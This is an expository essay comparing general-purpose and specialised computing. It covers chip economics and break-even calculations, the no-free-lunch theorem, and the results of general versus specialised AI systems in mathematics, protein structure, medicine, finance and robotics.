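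Selling one design to everybody also spreads its cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that a specialised chip made with the latest manufacturing technology had a fixed cost of about $80 million in 2018. That adds $80,000 to the price of each chip if 1,000 are sold, but only 80 cents if 100 million are sold. The maker of a universal processor could sell that many and spend the proceeds on a better processor, which attracted more buyers. Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories in a decade, and by one estimate processors became about 400,000 times faster after 1971.

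General-purpose computers also make it cheap to try new ideas. Suppose only one in a hundred ideas for using a computer is valuable, and nobody knows in advance which one. Trying them all costs $1 million if each takes $10,000 of programming, but $8 billion if each needs its own $80 million chip, and at that price most people would never start. AI researchers could try neural networks on video-game chips because those chips were programmable.

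A general-purpose machine can also do one job while it waits for another. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers considered special chips for the company's data centres as early as 2006. They decided that the few programs that would benefit could run almost for free on spare capacity, and "it's hard to improve on free".

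Economists call inventions with this sort of reach general purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, analysed how a few such technologies can drive whole eras of growth. In their account, many industries use these technologies, which have a lot of room for technical improvement and make research in those industries more productive. A faster processor, for example, lets a carmaker simulate more crashes before it builds a prototype. The carmaker's engineers then find uses for a processor that is faster still, so progress in each industry raises the return on progress in the other.

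The benefits of a general-purpose technology can take a long time to arrive. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models an economy in which one industry after another adopts such a technology, using the transistor as its case. In the model, growth goes through repeated two-phase cycles before it becomes sustained. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares information technology with electricity and finds that productivity slowed more in the computer era. A brain-like machine might therefore be very general and still disappoint its investors for years. It might also spread faster than computers did, if it could work out for itself how to be useful in a new industry.

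### The price of universality in theory

How much speed a universal machine must give up is partly a mathematical question. A 1966 result about Turing machines with several tapes, each with its own reading head, shows that the loss can be surprisingly small. A universal machine has a fixed number of tapes but must simulate machines with any number, so its speed depends on how efficiently a few tapes can simulate many.

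Hennie and Stearns, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, note that a one-tape machine sometimes needs about $T^2$ steps to do what a multitape machine does in $T$. They then prove that a two-tape machine can do it in about $T \log T$ steps.

The slow way is to store all the tapes side by side on one tape, with the symbols under the reading heads lined up in a "home" column. Whenever a head moves, the machine shifts that tape's whole record by one square. The record may grow to $T$ squares, so $T$ moves can take about $T^2$ steps.

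Hennie and Stearns avoid most of the sliding by leaving gaps. They divide the squares on each side of the home column into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 squares and so on, each with room for some extra symbols. Most moves disturb only the areas nearest home. Now and then those fill up or run out, and the machine has to reshuffle everything as far as area $i$, using the second tape as scratch paper. Such a reshuffle takes time proportional to $2^{i-1}$, but it leaves enough slack that the machine won't need another one of that size for about $2^{i-1}$ moves. With $c$ as a constant, the total is about

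$$\sum_{i=1}^{\log_2 T} \frac{T}{2^{i-1}} \times c\,2^{i-1} = c\,T\log_2 T.$$

For a calculation of a billion steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 30, so the two-tape machine needs about 30 billion steps, times the constant, while the one-tape machine might need a billion billion. A universal machine also has to look up each step in the other machine's table of rules, which multiplies the time by another factor that depends on the table but not on $T$.

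This slowdown is an upper limit, and a cleverer method might reduce it. But the limit leaves out most of what makes dedicated chips attractive. Hennie and Stearns count steps on machines that take one step at a time, whereas a circuit can do thousands of multiplications at once. Their count also ignores electricity use and the time it takes to fetch numbers from a distant memory chip. In practice, these matter more than the logarithmic slowdown.

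### Google's first special chip

In 2013, Google's engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would require the company to double its data centres. So Google stopped relying on spare capacity, and its engineers designed a chip for running trained neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). They had it working in the data centres 15 months later.

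The chip's main part was a grid of 256 by 256 small circuits, each of which multiplied two numbers and added the result to a running total. The numbers were mostly 8-bit integers, which are rather imprecise but usually good enough for a trained network. Multiplying two of them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers. Data passed straight from one circuit to the next, so the chip read its memory less often. The control logic took up only 2 per cent of the chip's area.

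Jouppi and colleagues compared chips in service in 2015 and found the TPU about 15 to 30 times faster, on average, than an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip, and 30 to 80 times better in operations per watt. The graphics chip did badly partly because it works best on large batches, and people waiting for a search result won't wait for a batch to fill. Still, the gap is large enough to make the first premise convincing for calculations of this kind.

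The TPU was much less specialised than it sounds, though. It had to run six different programs, which represented 95 per cent of Google's demand for trained networks, and its designers made it flexible enough for networks that did not yet exist. Most chip designers were then concentrating on convolutional networks, which made up only 5 per cent of the work. None of the six programs was a transformer, yet later TPUs power Google's Gemini models. Google had specialised the chip for multiplying tables of numbers, and transformers also spend most of their time doing that.

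Thompson and Spanuth think that many other users will leave universal processors and that the cycle that once favoured generality will reverse. Slower improvement gives customers less reason to buy a new processor, and lower sales leave less money to develop the next one, which slows improvement further. Users with special chips would then move into a "fast lane" while everyone else stayed in a "slow lane".

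Calculations gain most from specialized chips when they can run in parallel, follow a regular pattern, need few memory accesses and tolerate imprecise numbers. Thompson and Spanuth expect databases to be left behind because they don't fit this description. They expect the same for scientists with rare calculations, and for anyone whose calculations change too quickly for chip design to keep up. A brain-like design would probably be in that last group for years, because its developers would still be changing the algorithm. Until they settled on one, they would have to use chips suited to other calculations.

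### When a special chip pays for itself

Suppose a special chip costs $100 million to design and cuts the cost of some job from $1 to $0.10. Each job then saves $0.90, so the chip pays for itself after

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{1 - 0.10} \approx 111 \text{ million jobs.}$$

Anyone with fewer jobs should buy a general chip, even though it costs ten times as much per job.

General chips don't stand still in the meantime. If they improve by 40 per cent a year, a tenfold lead lasts

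$$\frac{\log 10}{\log 1.4} \approx 6.8 \text{ years.}$$

The saving also shrinks as the general chip catches up. A firm that does one job a year would save about $2 in total before the lead disappeared:

$$\int_0^{6.8} \left(1.4^{-t} - 0.1\right) dt \approx 2.0.$$

To recover $100 million, it therefore needs about 50 million jobs a year, or roughly 340 million over the period, three times the simple break-even figure. At 8 per cent improvement a year, the same tenfold lead would last about 30 years, longer than anyone is likely to keep a chip.

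Thompson and Spanuth did this calculation more carefully. In their version, a customer compares one special chip with a series of improving universal ones. They used two observed rates of progress, 48 per cent a year at the peak of the old boom and 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. The table gives the number of special chips a maker would have to build to justify the investment.

| Yearly improvement in universal processors | Special chip 100 times faster | Special chip twice as fast |
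|---|---|---|
| 48% | 83,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 8% | 15,000 | 81,000 |

When ordinary chips were improving at their old rate, even special hardware with a hundredfold advantage was hard to sell. The computer's success against dedicated circuits therefore depended largely on how fast it was improving, as well as on how many things it could do. Neuromorphic chips face the same problem as other special hardware, since their makers would have to find a large market for brain-like algorithms before ordinary chips caught up.

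Thompson and Spanuth describe a slowdown in universal processors, but AI chips have been improving much faster. According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, a TPU that Google announced in April 2026 has 80 per cent better performance per dollar than the previous generation. If a gain of that size came every year, a tenfold lead would last only about four years.

### A chip for one model

The most extreme specialisation so far comes from Taalas, a Toronto company that builds a single trained model into a chip. An ordinary AI chip keeps a model's weights in separate memory and fetches them repeatedly. Taalas fixes the weights in the transistors, next to the circuits that use them. Its first chip, unveiled in February 2026, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* gives its speed as 17,000 tokens a second for each user. CNX Software's *Taalas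 HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions in the public demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that, by Taalas's own measurements, the chip runs at 73 times the rate of Nvidia's H200 graphics chip and uses a tenth of the power.

Users give up quality as well as flexibility. Bajic, who co-founded Taalas, acknowledges that the chip answers somewhat less well than the same model on a graphics chip, because the company rounded the weights to 3 and 6 bits. Willison (2026) points out in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the model dated from July 2024, some 19 months before the chip appeared. A customer who wants a newer model needs a new chip. Better models may therefore threaten this kind of hardware more than better graphics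 chips do, since a tenfold saving that could last seven years isn't worth much if nobody wants the model after one year.

Taalas has tried to make its chips cheap to replace. Only two of the chip's 100 or more layers change from one model to the next, and the company says it can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. It developed its first product with 24 people and $30 million. The $100 million design cost in the break-even calculation therefore looks too high for a company that can reuse most of an earlier design. At a design cost of $10 million, the break-even point would fall to 11 million jobs.

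AI may reduce the cost further. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and checked an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. Redwood was then running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so the two weeks did not include making dedicated silicon. But if design becomes very cheap, the old economic case for generality weakens, because creating new hardware would become a little more like writing new software.

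Chipmakers are investing in both approaches. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and completed the purchase in November for about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion in conditional payments (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its graphics chips and isn't presenting it as a replacement for them (AMD, 2026). Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July that no single chip suits every use. She still expected graphics chips to keep most of the market because they can run new models as they appear (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*).

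Google has moved in the same direction more cautiously. Its 2026 TPUs come in one version for training models and another for running them, the first such split since the line began in 2015, according to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*. Vahdat says that both can still run varied workloads. He also says that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so Google has to guess years ahead what its customers will need. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued in 1992 that progress can slow for everyone when the makers and users of a technology have trouble forecasting each other's developments. Google reduces this problem by designing its chips and its models together, which a small laboratory with an unusual brain-like algorithm can't do.

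The meaning of "general-purpose" has also changed. Thompson and Spanuth treat the graphics chip as the most common kind of specialised processor, but by 2026 권 was calling it general-purpose, in contrast to a Taalas chip. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a graphics chip is narrower than an ordinary processor and much broader than a chip that runs one model. The first premise of the computing argument is true at each of these levels of specialisation, but that makes it less useful as a defence of the brain, since it's unclear which level the brain is at.

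### The brain as a dedicated chip

In some ways the brain resembles the Taalas chip more than it resembles a laptop. It stores what it knows in the same place that it computes, uses little power, and can't load another brain's knowledge. People follow programs by hand far too slowly for the brain to be general in the way a laptop is. Its generality lies in learning new jobs without anyone writing a program for them. (How wide this ability is remains in dispute.)

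The Taalas chip shows that specialised hardware can support a general system. It runs only one model, but that model can answer questions about cookery or tax law. The brain may likewise be a circuit that runs just one learning algorithm, with the important difference that its connections keep changing while the chip's weights are almost entirely fixed. If so, the third premise is wrong as it stands. The brain would be general because its one algorithm can learn many things, not because it can run any program, as a computer can.

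The argument also depends on what hardware a brain-like machine would use. On graphics chips, it would be one more program, and the same chips could run rival programs. The success of general-purpose computers would then be a reason to own the chips, but it would support a program modelled on the cortex no more than any other program. A machine built on neuromorphic chips would be specialized hardware, and the history of computing suggests that such hardware usually struggled until its market was large.

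Supporters can still defend part of the premise. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg count the steam engine and the electric motor among the technologies that may have driven growth, and neither can run a program. A technology can therefore be general in the economist's sense without being universal in Turing's. A brain-like machine that could learn most jobs would be useful in most industries, and this is the part of the comparison the argument depends on.

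### What the computer had that brains lack

The world already has more than eight billion human brains, so general intelligence is not scarce. If brain-like machines each cost as much as a person, learned as slowly and could pass on what they knew only by talking, they would have roughly the same effect as a somewhat larger population. To change the world as computers did, they would need an advantage that human brains lack.

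Exact copying is the best candidate. If a person takes thirty hours to learn to drive, a million people need 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 years of continuous practice. A machine that stores its connections as numbers could learn once, and its owner could copy the result a million times. Ordinary digital hardware makes this possible, whether or not the design resembles a brain. Copying might become harder if engineers imitated the brain's physical parts too closely. A learned skill that depended on the quirks of one chip, as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit did, might not work on another.

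Fast reprogramming is a less clear advantage than it looks. A computer loads a program in seconds, but only after programmers have spent months or years writing it. A brain-like machine would learn without a programmer and might take just as long. But once it had learned, its owner could keep one trained copy for each job and swap them as needed. If a copy took up $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits, Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the brain's synapses, then at 100 gigabytes a second it would load in about ten minutes, which is slow for a computer program but much faster than retraining a person for a new job.

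Computing's rate of improvement may be the hardest thing to match. Processors improved enormously within a few decades, while the human brain hardly changed. A brain-like machine running on digital chips would benefit from better chips, like any other program. Whether its design could improve as quickly depends, as with an emulation, on how well its makers understood it.

So the traits most likely to make a brain-like machine transformative are mostly ones it would share with computers, and today's language models already have them. Engineers can copy a language model exactly, load it in minutes and run it on better chips next year. This is also a problem for the second premise, because computers usually didn't have to compete with dedicated circuits. For most jobs no such circuit existed, so the computer was often the best option available, even if a better circuit was possible in theory.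 A firm that bought a computer to run its payroll was replacing clerks with pens and adding machines. A brain-like machine, by contrast, would enter a market that already has copyable general systems and cheap specialised ones. It wouldn't need to be the best at everything, but it would have to offer some customers better value than what they already had, perhaps by learning a new job from thirty hours of practice where a language model needed thousands.

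## Specialised and general AI systems compared

A brain-like machine would compete with general language models and with specialised systems, which engineers design or train for one task or a few related ones. If specialised systems nearly always perform better, the brain's breadth is a poor model to copy. LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general, draws roughly this conclusion, and a well-known theorem seems to support him.

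### No free lunch

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other if we average their results over every possible problem. In 1996, David Wolpert proved this for learning from examples, and a year later he and William Macready published a version for search and optimisation.

Suppose someone has studied a hundred mushrooms and now has to say whether each of two new ones is poisonous. There are four possible answers. The table shows how many mushrooms each of three predictions would get right in each case.

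| True answer | Prediction: both poisonous | Prediction: both safe | Prediction: only the first poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both poisonous | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second poisonous | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both safe | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any prediction about the two unseen mushrooms gets one right on average across the four possible answers, because each mushroom is poisonous in exactly two of them. An expert therefore does no better on average than someone tossing a coin. With $n$ unseen cases, the average is $n/2$. The hundred earlier mushrooms don't help, since all four answers are consistent with them.

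This only works if the four answers are equally likely. If both new mushrooms look just like ones that have killed people, "both poisonous" might have a probability of 97 per cent and each other answer 1 per cent. Someone who predicts that both are poisonous can then expect to get

$$0.97 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1 = 1.96$$

right, while someone who predicts that both are safe can expect 0.04. The better predictor assumes that mushrooms that look alike have similar effects, an inductive bias that happens to suit this planet.

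Nearly all the problems in the theorem's average are arbitrary lists that nobody needs to learn, like most of the rules in LeCun's count. Legg and Hutter's measure gives such problems very little weight, so some agents are better than others under that measure.

The theorem therefore rules out a system that succeeds at every conceivable problem, but it allows one system to be good at medicine, plumbing and chess, because those problems have structure and share some of it. The theorem is not an argument for specialised systems either, because their predictions are also right only half the time on average across all conceivable problems.

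Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers literally every computable task, which is fair. They then restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, and it assumes that the system has to learn each task from nothing, whereas a child who learns to read can use that skill to study both chemistry and law.

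### Tasks that interfere

Their better argument is about a smaller number of tasks that interfere with each other, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. For example, a network with a single weight $w$ might have to learn two tasks, one with loss $(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$, and another with loss $(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = -1$. A network trained on both will settle at $w = 0$, where each loss is 1, while two separate networks would each reach a loss of 0.

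If both tasks had gone best near $w = 1$, sharing the weight would not have hurt performance on either, and training on one would have helped with the other. A larger network can also learn to identify the task and use different weights for each. Whether tasks interfere therefore depends on how similar they are and on the network's capacity. This has to be tested by experiment because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

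Goldfeder and colleagues draw on biology and economics to support their case for specialised AI. An animal adapted to several environments rarely has the ideal traits for any of them, and a company that does many things adequately can lose to one that does a single thing well. They add that planning in arbitrary environments quickly becomes impossible to compute in the worst case, while a specialist can limit what it has to plan for. In their view, protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AI systems.

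Their protein example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It also illustrates their distinction between domain knowledge, which is what engineers build into a system about its subject, and domain focus, which is training the system only on that subject. They agree with Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* that built-in knowledge matters less as computing power grows, but they expect domain focus to remain useful.

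AlphaFold's history fits this fairly well, because its engineers removed domain knowledge from later versions but kept the system specialised. The 2021 version compared each protein with its relatives in other species, because amino acids that change together during evolution are often neighbours in the folded shape. It also treated amino acids as rigid pieces joined at adjustable angles. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, relied much less on the comparison with relatives and predicted the positions of atoms directly.

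But they had also widened the focus. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than tools built specifically for some of those combinations, even though this field provides the best example of specialisation. Drugs and proteins obey the same chemistry, so one network could use what it learned about each.

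### Measuring adaptability

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of AGI. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't do. They leave open how to decide what is useful. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because nobody could finish testing the skills one at a time.

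A single system that could do all this would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense and would probably be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. Apart from how to use the word "general", the disagreement with Hassabis is mainly about whether one system should learn everything or many systems should specialise.

General models have so far done well on their proposed measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and the rules. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its position. Counting actions leaves out the enormous amount of text the model had already learned from, and the games are turn-based,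 so nothing happens while it thinks. Still, it adapted quickly to games it didn't know.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that today's language models are the way to reach their goal. They cite LeCun's argument that errors pile up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the chance that $n$ tokens are all correct is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

Models now routinely check and revise their own work, so a proof that takes many thousands of tokens to find can still be correct. Without such correction, a model that averaged one error per thousand tokens would produce a flawless 1,000-token answer 37 per cent of the time, and a flawless 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

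### Three older arguments

People were making the case for specialised machines long before language models. Three days after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether researchers overrated generality, in *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (Hanson, 1997). Deep Blue was narrow and used fairly standard software engineering. Hanson pointed out that general software runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain. It would also need a huge store of common sense, which someone would have to write down.

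He also thought the benefits might be small, because the world already had plenty of people whose jobs used only a fraction of what they could learn. If people kept doing the general reasoning and computers did routine work, the boundary between the two kinds of work might move slowly. He even thought people who learned to speed up their own brains might never lose the general tasks to AI.

Hanson was right about the cost of programming general knowledge by hand, but training on text has since made most of that programming unnecessary. His point about the benefits of general knowledge holds up better, since a company that needs a machine to read postal codes doesn't need it to discuss philosophy as well.

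Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, made a similar argument from economics in 2011. A modern economy depends on extreme specialisation, and machines had taken over human mental work one piece at a time, starting with arithmetic and moving on to accounting and typesetting. He expected specialised machines to easily beat any general intelligence in the market.

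Some of the reasons people specialise don't apply to machines, though. Surgeons rarely practise law as well, partly because each profession takes years to learn and a person can be in only one place at a time. A company can train one model in both subjects and run as many copies as it needs. Szabo's argument is stronger where the narrow machine is much cheaper to run, as in payroll arithmetic, which companies do with conventional software rather than a language model.

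Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought specialisation could lead to superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited job such as translating documents or designing circuits. One service would develop new services. The collection could then take on any task, although no single service would be a general agent with its own plans. Drexler thought such a collection was more likely than a single general agent and would be easier to control.

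In 2026 AI services exist, but many of them are the same few general models with different instructions, which is not quite what Drexler described. His idea that new abilities come from a process that makes specialists has proved more accurate, as the work on robots shows.

### What general systems gain

General systems have two advantages that tend to be missing from these arguments. The simpler one is that their training cost is spread over many kinds of work. If a model costs $1 billion to train and does 10,000 kinds of work, training costs $100,000 for each kind. A firm that wants its own specialised system has to collect data, hire engineers and pay for the whole system itself. Specialised chips have the same difficulty competing with universal processors.

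The other advantage is transfer, the opposite of interference between tasks. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot software, compares 21 language models on tests of programming and robot control. The models' rankings on the two have a correlation of 0.81, which makes sense because these models control robots by writing code.

The newest models do better with robots than their programming would predict. Playground rates systems so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of winning a comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the trend, and

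$$10^{382/400} \approx 9,$$

so its odds are about nine times what its programming skill suggests. Playground thinks the developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but its data can't confirm this. If it's right, transfer brought general models a long way and domain focus did the rest.

### Divided on the inside

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. In a mixture, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If the token arrives as a list of numbers $x$, the layer computes

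$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is the influence the router gives it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It can store a great deal without having to use all of it at every step.

Goldfeder and colleagues regard the use of such models as an admission that uniform sharing doesn't work, since breadth seems to require specialised parts. A defender of general systems can answer that each is still a single model, that all tokens pass through the same attention layers, and that nobody chose what the experts specialise in.

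The "experts" in a mixture of experts do not necessarily specialise by subject. When the French company Mistral AI examined its model Mixtral in 2024, it found no obvious division by topic. The router sent papers on biology and philosophy to much the same experts, and seemed to respond more to form, such as the indentation in computer code. A mixture of experts is good evidence that activating only part of a network saves computation, but it gives little support for using a separate AI for a task such as folding laundry.

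The brain also activates only some of its neurons at a time, and it has regions with different jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues call it "a system of systems" and infer that machines will need a similar variety of parts. But the brain is not clear evidence for either side, because it is a general learner made of specialised regions, and Byrnes and George think much of it runs a single algorithm.

### Mathematics

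General AI systems have overtaken specialised ones most clearly in mathematics. In July 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems tried the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AlphaProof, which had learned by trial and error to write proofs in the formal language Lean, solved three. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

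A year later OpenAI and Google entered general language models, which read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Aristotle, a specialised system from the start-up Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five.

By the autumn of 2026, the contest was no longer a demanding test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The same model browses the web, writes software and, in a test by the data company Toloka, picked up objects with a pair of robot arms.

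Breadth probably helps in research mathematics, where a proof in one area may need an idea from another. Proofs are also text, so a language model can train on millions of them, with a computer checking the results. But a focus on mathematics helped too. Google gave its 2025 model extra training in multi-step reasoning and proofs, a collection of good solutions, and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. A general model with a lot of mathematical training beat a system limited to mathematics, so generality alone doesn't explain the result.

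### Protein structure

Protein structure prediction is a better field for specialised systems. Every two years, researchers hold a blind test in which entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020, and the best entries in 2024 still relied on some form of AlphaFold.

This lead comes partly from the data. AlphaFold learned from around 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century, recorded as atomic coordinates rather than text. A model trained on every biology textbook can answer many questions about proteins, but it has had little training in placing thousands of atoms. A specialised system also performs a single task, so its designers can build the whole network around that task.

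A system's design may matter less than its training. Apple's SimpleFold (2025) predicts protein structures with ordinary transformer blocks, without AlphaFold's special components for keeping distances consistent, and does nearly as well on standard tests. It is still a specialist because it was trained only on proteins. If that pattern continues, specialist and general systems in this field will differ mainly in their training data. A general model could in principle be trained on proteins too, though for now it is easier for it to run AlphaFold.

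### Medicine and finance

The best-known head-to-head tests in medicine date from 2023 and 2024. Both kinds of model have improved greatly since, but the tests are still informative about what specialisation adds. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra training on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then tested GPT-4, a general model, without changing its weights. They showed it similar questions with worked answers and took a vote over several attempts, with the answer options in a different order each time. GPT-4 scored 90.2%, as reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023).

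In 2024, Google's Med-Gemini, a medical version of a newer general model, scored 91.1%. The lead had gone back and forth within about a year, each time passing to a system built on a stronger general model.

These models differed in size and much else, so the results don't isolate the effect of medical training. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing each medical model against the general model it was built from. When both were given three examples first, the medical version was significantly better in only 12.1% of cases and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no clear difference in the rest. Some of the extra training had apparently damaged the models' existing knowledge.

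The result was similar in finance. In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on general text and an even larger amount of financial text. In a comparison by Xianzhi Li and colleagues, GPT-4, released the same month, correctly answered about 76% of questions that required calculations from company reports, against 43% for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 was presumably far larger, so the comparison is better evidence of the risk of spending a lot on a specialised model just before a better general one appears than of the value of financial text as training material.

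Li and colleagues also found that small models trained for a single job could beat GPT-4, for example at working out how two names in a report are related. Language models should do best on text questions, so the examination results may not carry over to clinical work such as reading scans or monitoring a patient, where a hospital has data that never appeared on the web.

### Robots

Until recently, robotics seemed likely to remain a field for specialised systems. Grasping and walking are easy for people but hard for computers, while chess is hard for people but easy for computers. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. Language models also learn mostly from text, which contains very little information about things like how firmly to grip a mug.

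In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept any notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of these 100 new scenes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

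The average doesn't show how widely results varied by task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. Moravec's paradox still seems to hold, at least for soft or slippery objects.

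Google DeepMind took the more specialised route. Parada announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, it controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid robot that picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

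The 96% and 61% results are not directly comparable because one test took place on real production lines and the other in a simulator. One had a single task, for which engineers had given the model a few weeks of extra training, and the other had ten tasks with five practice attempts each. 宋 (2026) notes in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google also hasn't disclosed how many trials there were or how long each took.

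The Google model's results on other tasks vary as widely as GPT-6.2 Astra's. It closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, moved a hanging mug to a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The type of hand also matters. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the previous version screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time and unscrewed one 92% of the time with five-fingered hands, and succeeded at precise insertion about 90% of the time with simple grippers.

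Small numbers of trials add to the uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted the conveyor part ten times out of ten, which looks better than 96%. A system that really succeeds only three times in four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of ten successes in a row. Ten trials can't tell an excellent system from a decent one, and a factory cares about exactly that difference. If the 96% at Mercedes applies to each bracket, a container of 20 brackets would be entirely right less than half the time:

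$$0.96^{20} \approx 0.44.$$

Tests that give both kinds of system the same tasks are more useful. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes one such test, run in simulation. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) dates it to 20 October. Four general models beat the dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated model, Paimon, at manipulation, which included opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a pan but held it too awkwardly to lift, then succeeded when the testers told it to use the handles.

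By late November, language models ranked ahead of every dedicated robot model, holding the first two places in Playground's index, which combines results from many tests. On one test with real robots, the best language model still completed only about one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took around 30 minutes and $115 of computation. Playground calculates that if progress since September continued for a year, the success rate would reach nine in ten, with each success taking three minutes and $12 of computation. This projection extends a three-month trend to four times its length, so it's closer to a possibility than a forecast.

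### What decides the contest

The break-even calculation for special chips works for other specialists too. If a dedicated controller costs $1 million to develop and $1 each time it does a job that costs $115 with a language model, it pays for itself after

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{115 - 1} \approx 8{,}800 \text{ jobs.}$$

A production line that does one job a minute gets there in about six days. A household that does one a week needs 169 years. If the language model's price falls to $12, the production line needs two months, so it would still buy the specialist. (It couldn't wait 30 minutes for each part in any case.)

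Volume matters less if the job keeps changing. A new car model may need different brackets in different bins, and then someone has to retrain a specialised controller, while a general system may need only new instructions. When the rules of a puzzle never change, a specialised system can be very small. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, has a few million parameters.

Data can give specialists an advantage that price doesn't remove. Biologists had data on protein structures that text couldn't replace, and a hospital or a car maker may have its own records. This advantage lasts only while the developers of general models lack the data or choose not to use it. Bloomberg had decades of financial documents, but its model still lost to a general one at a task where a better grasp of language and arithmetic mattered more than the documents.

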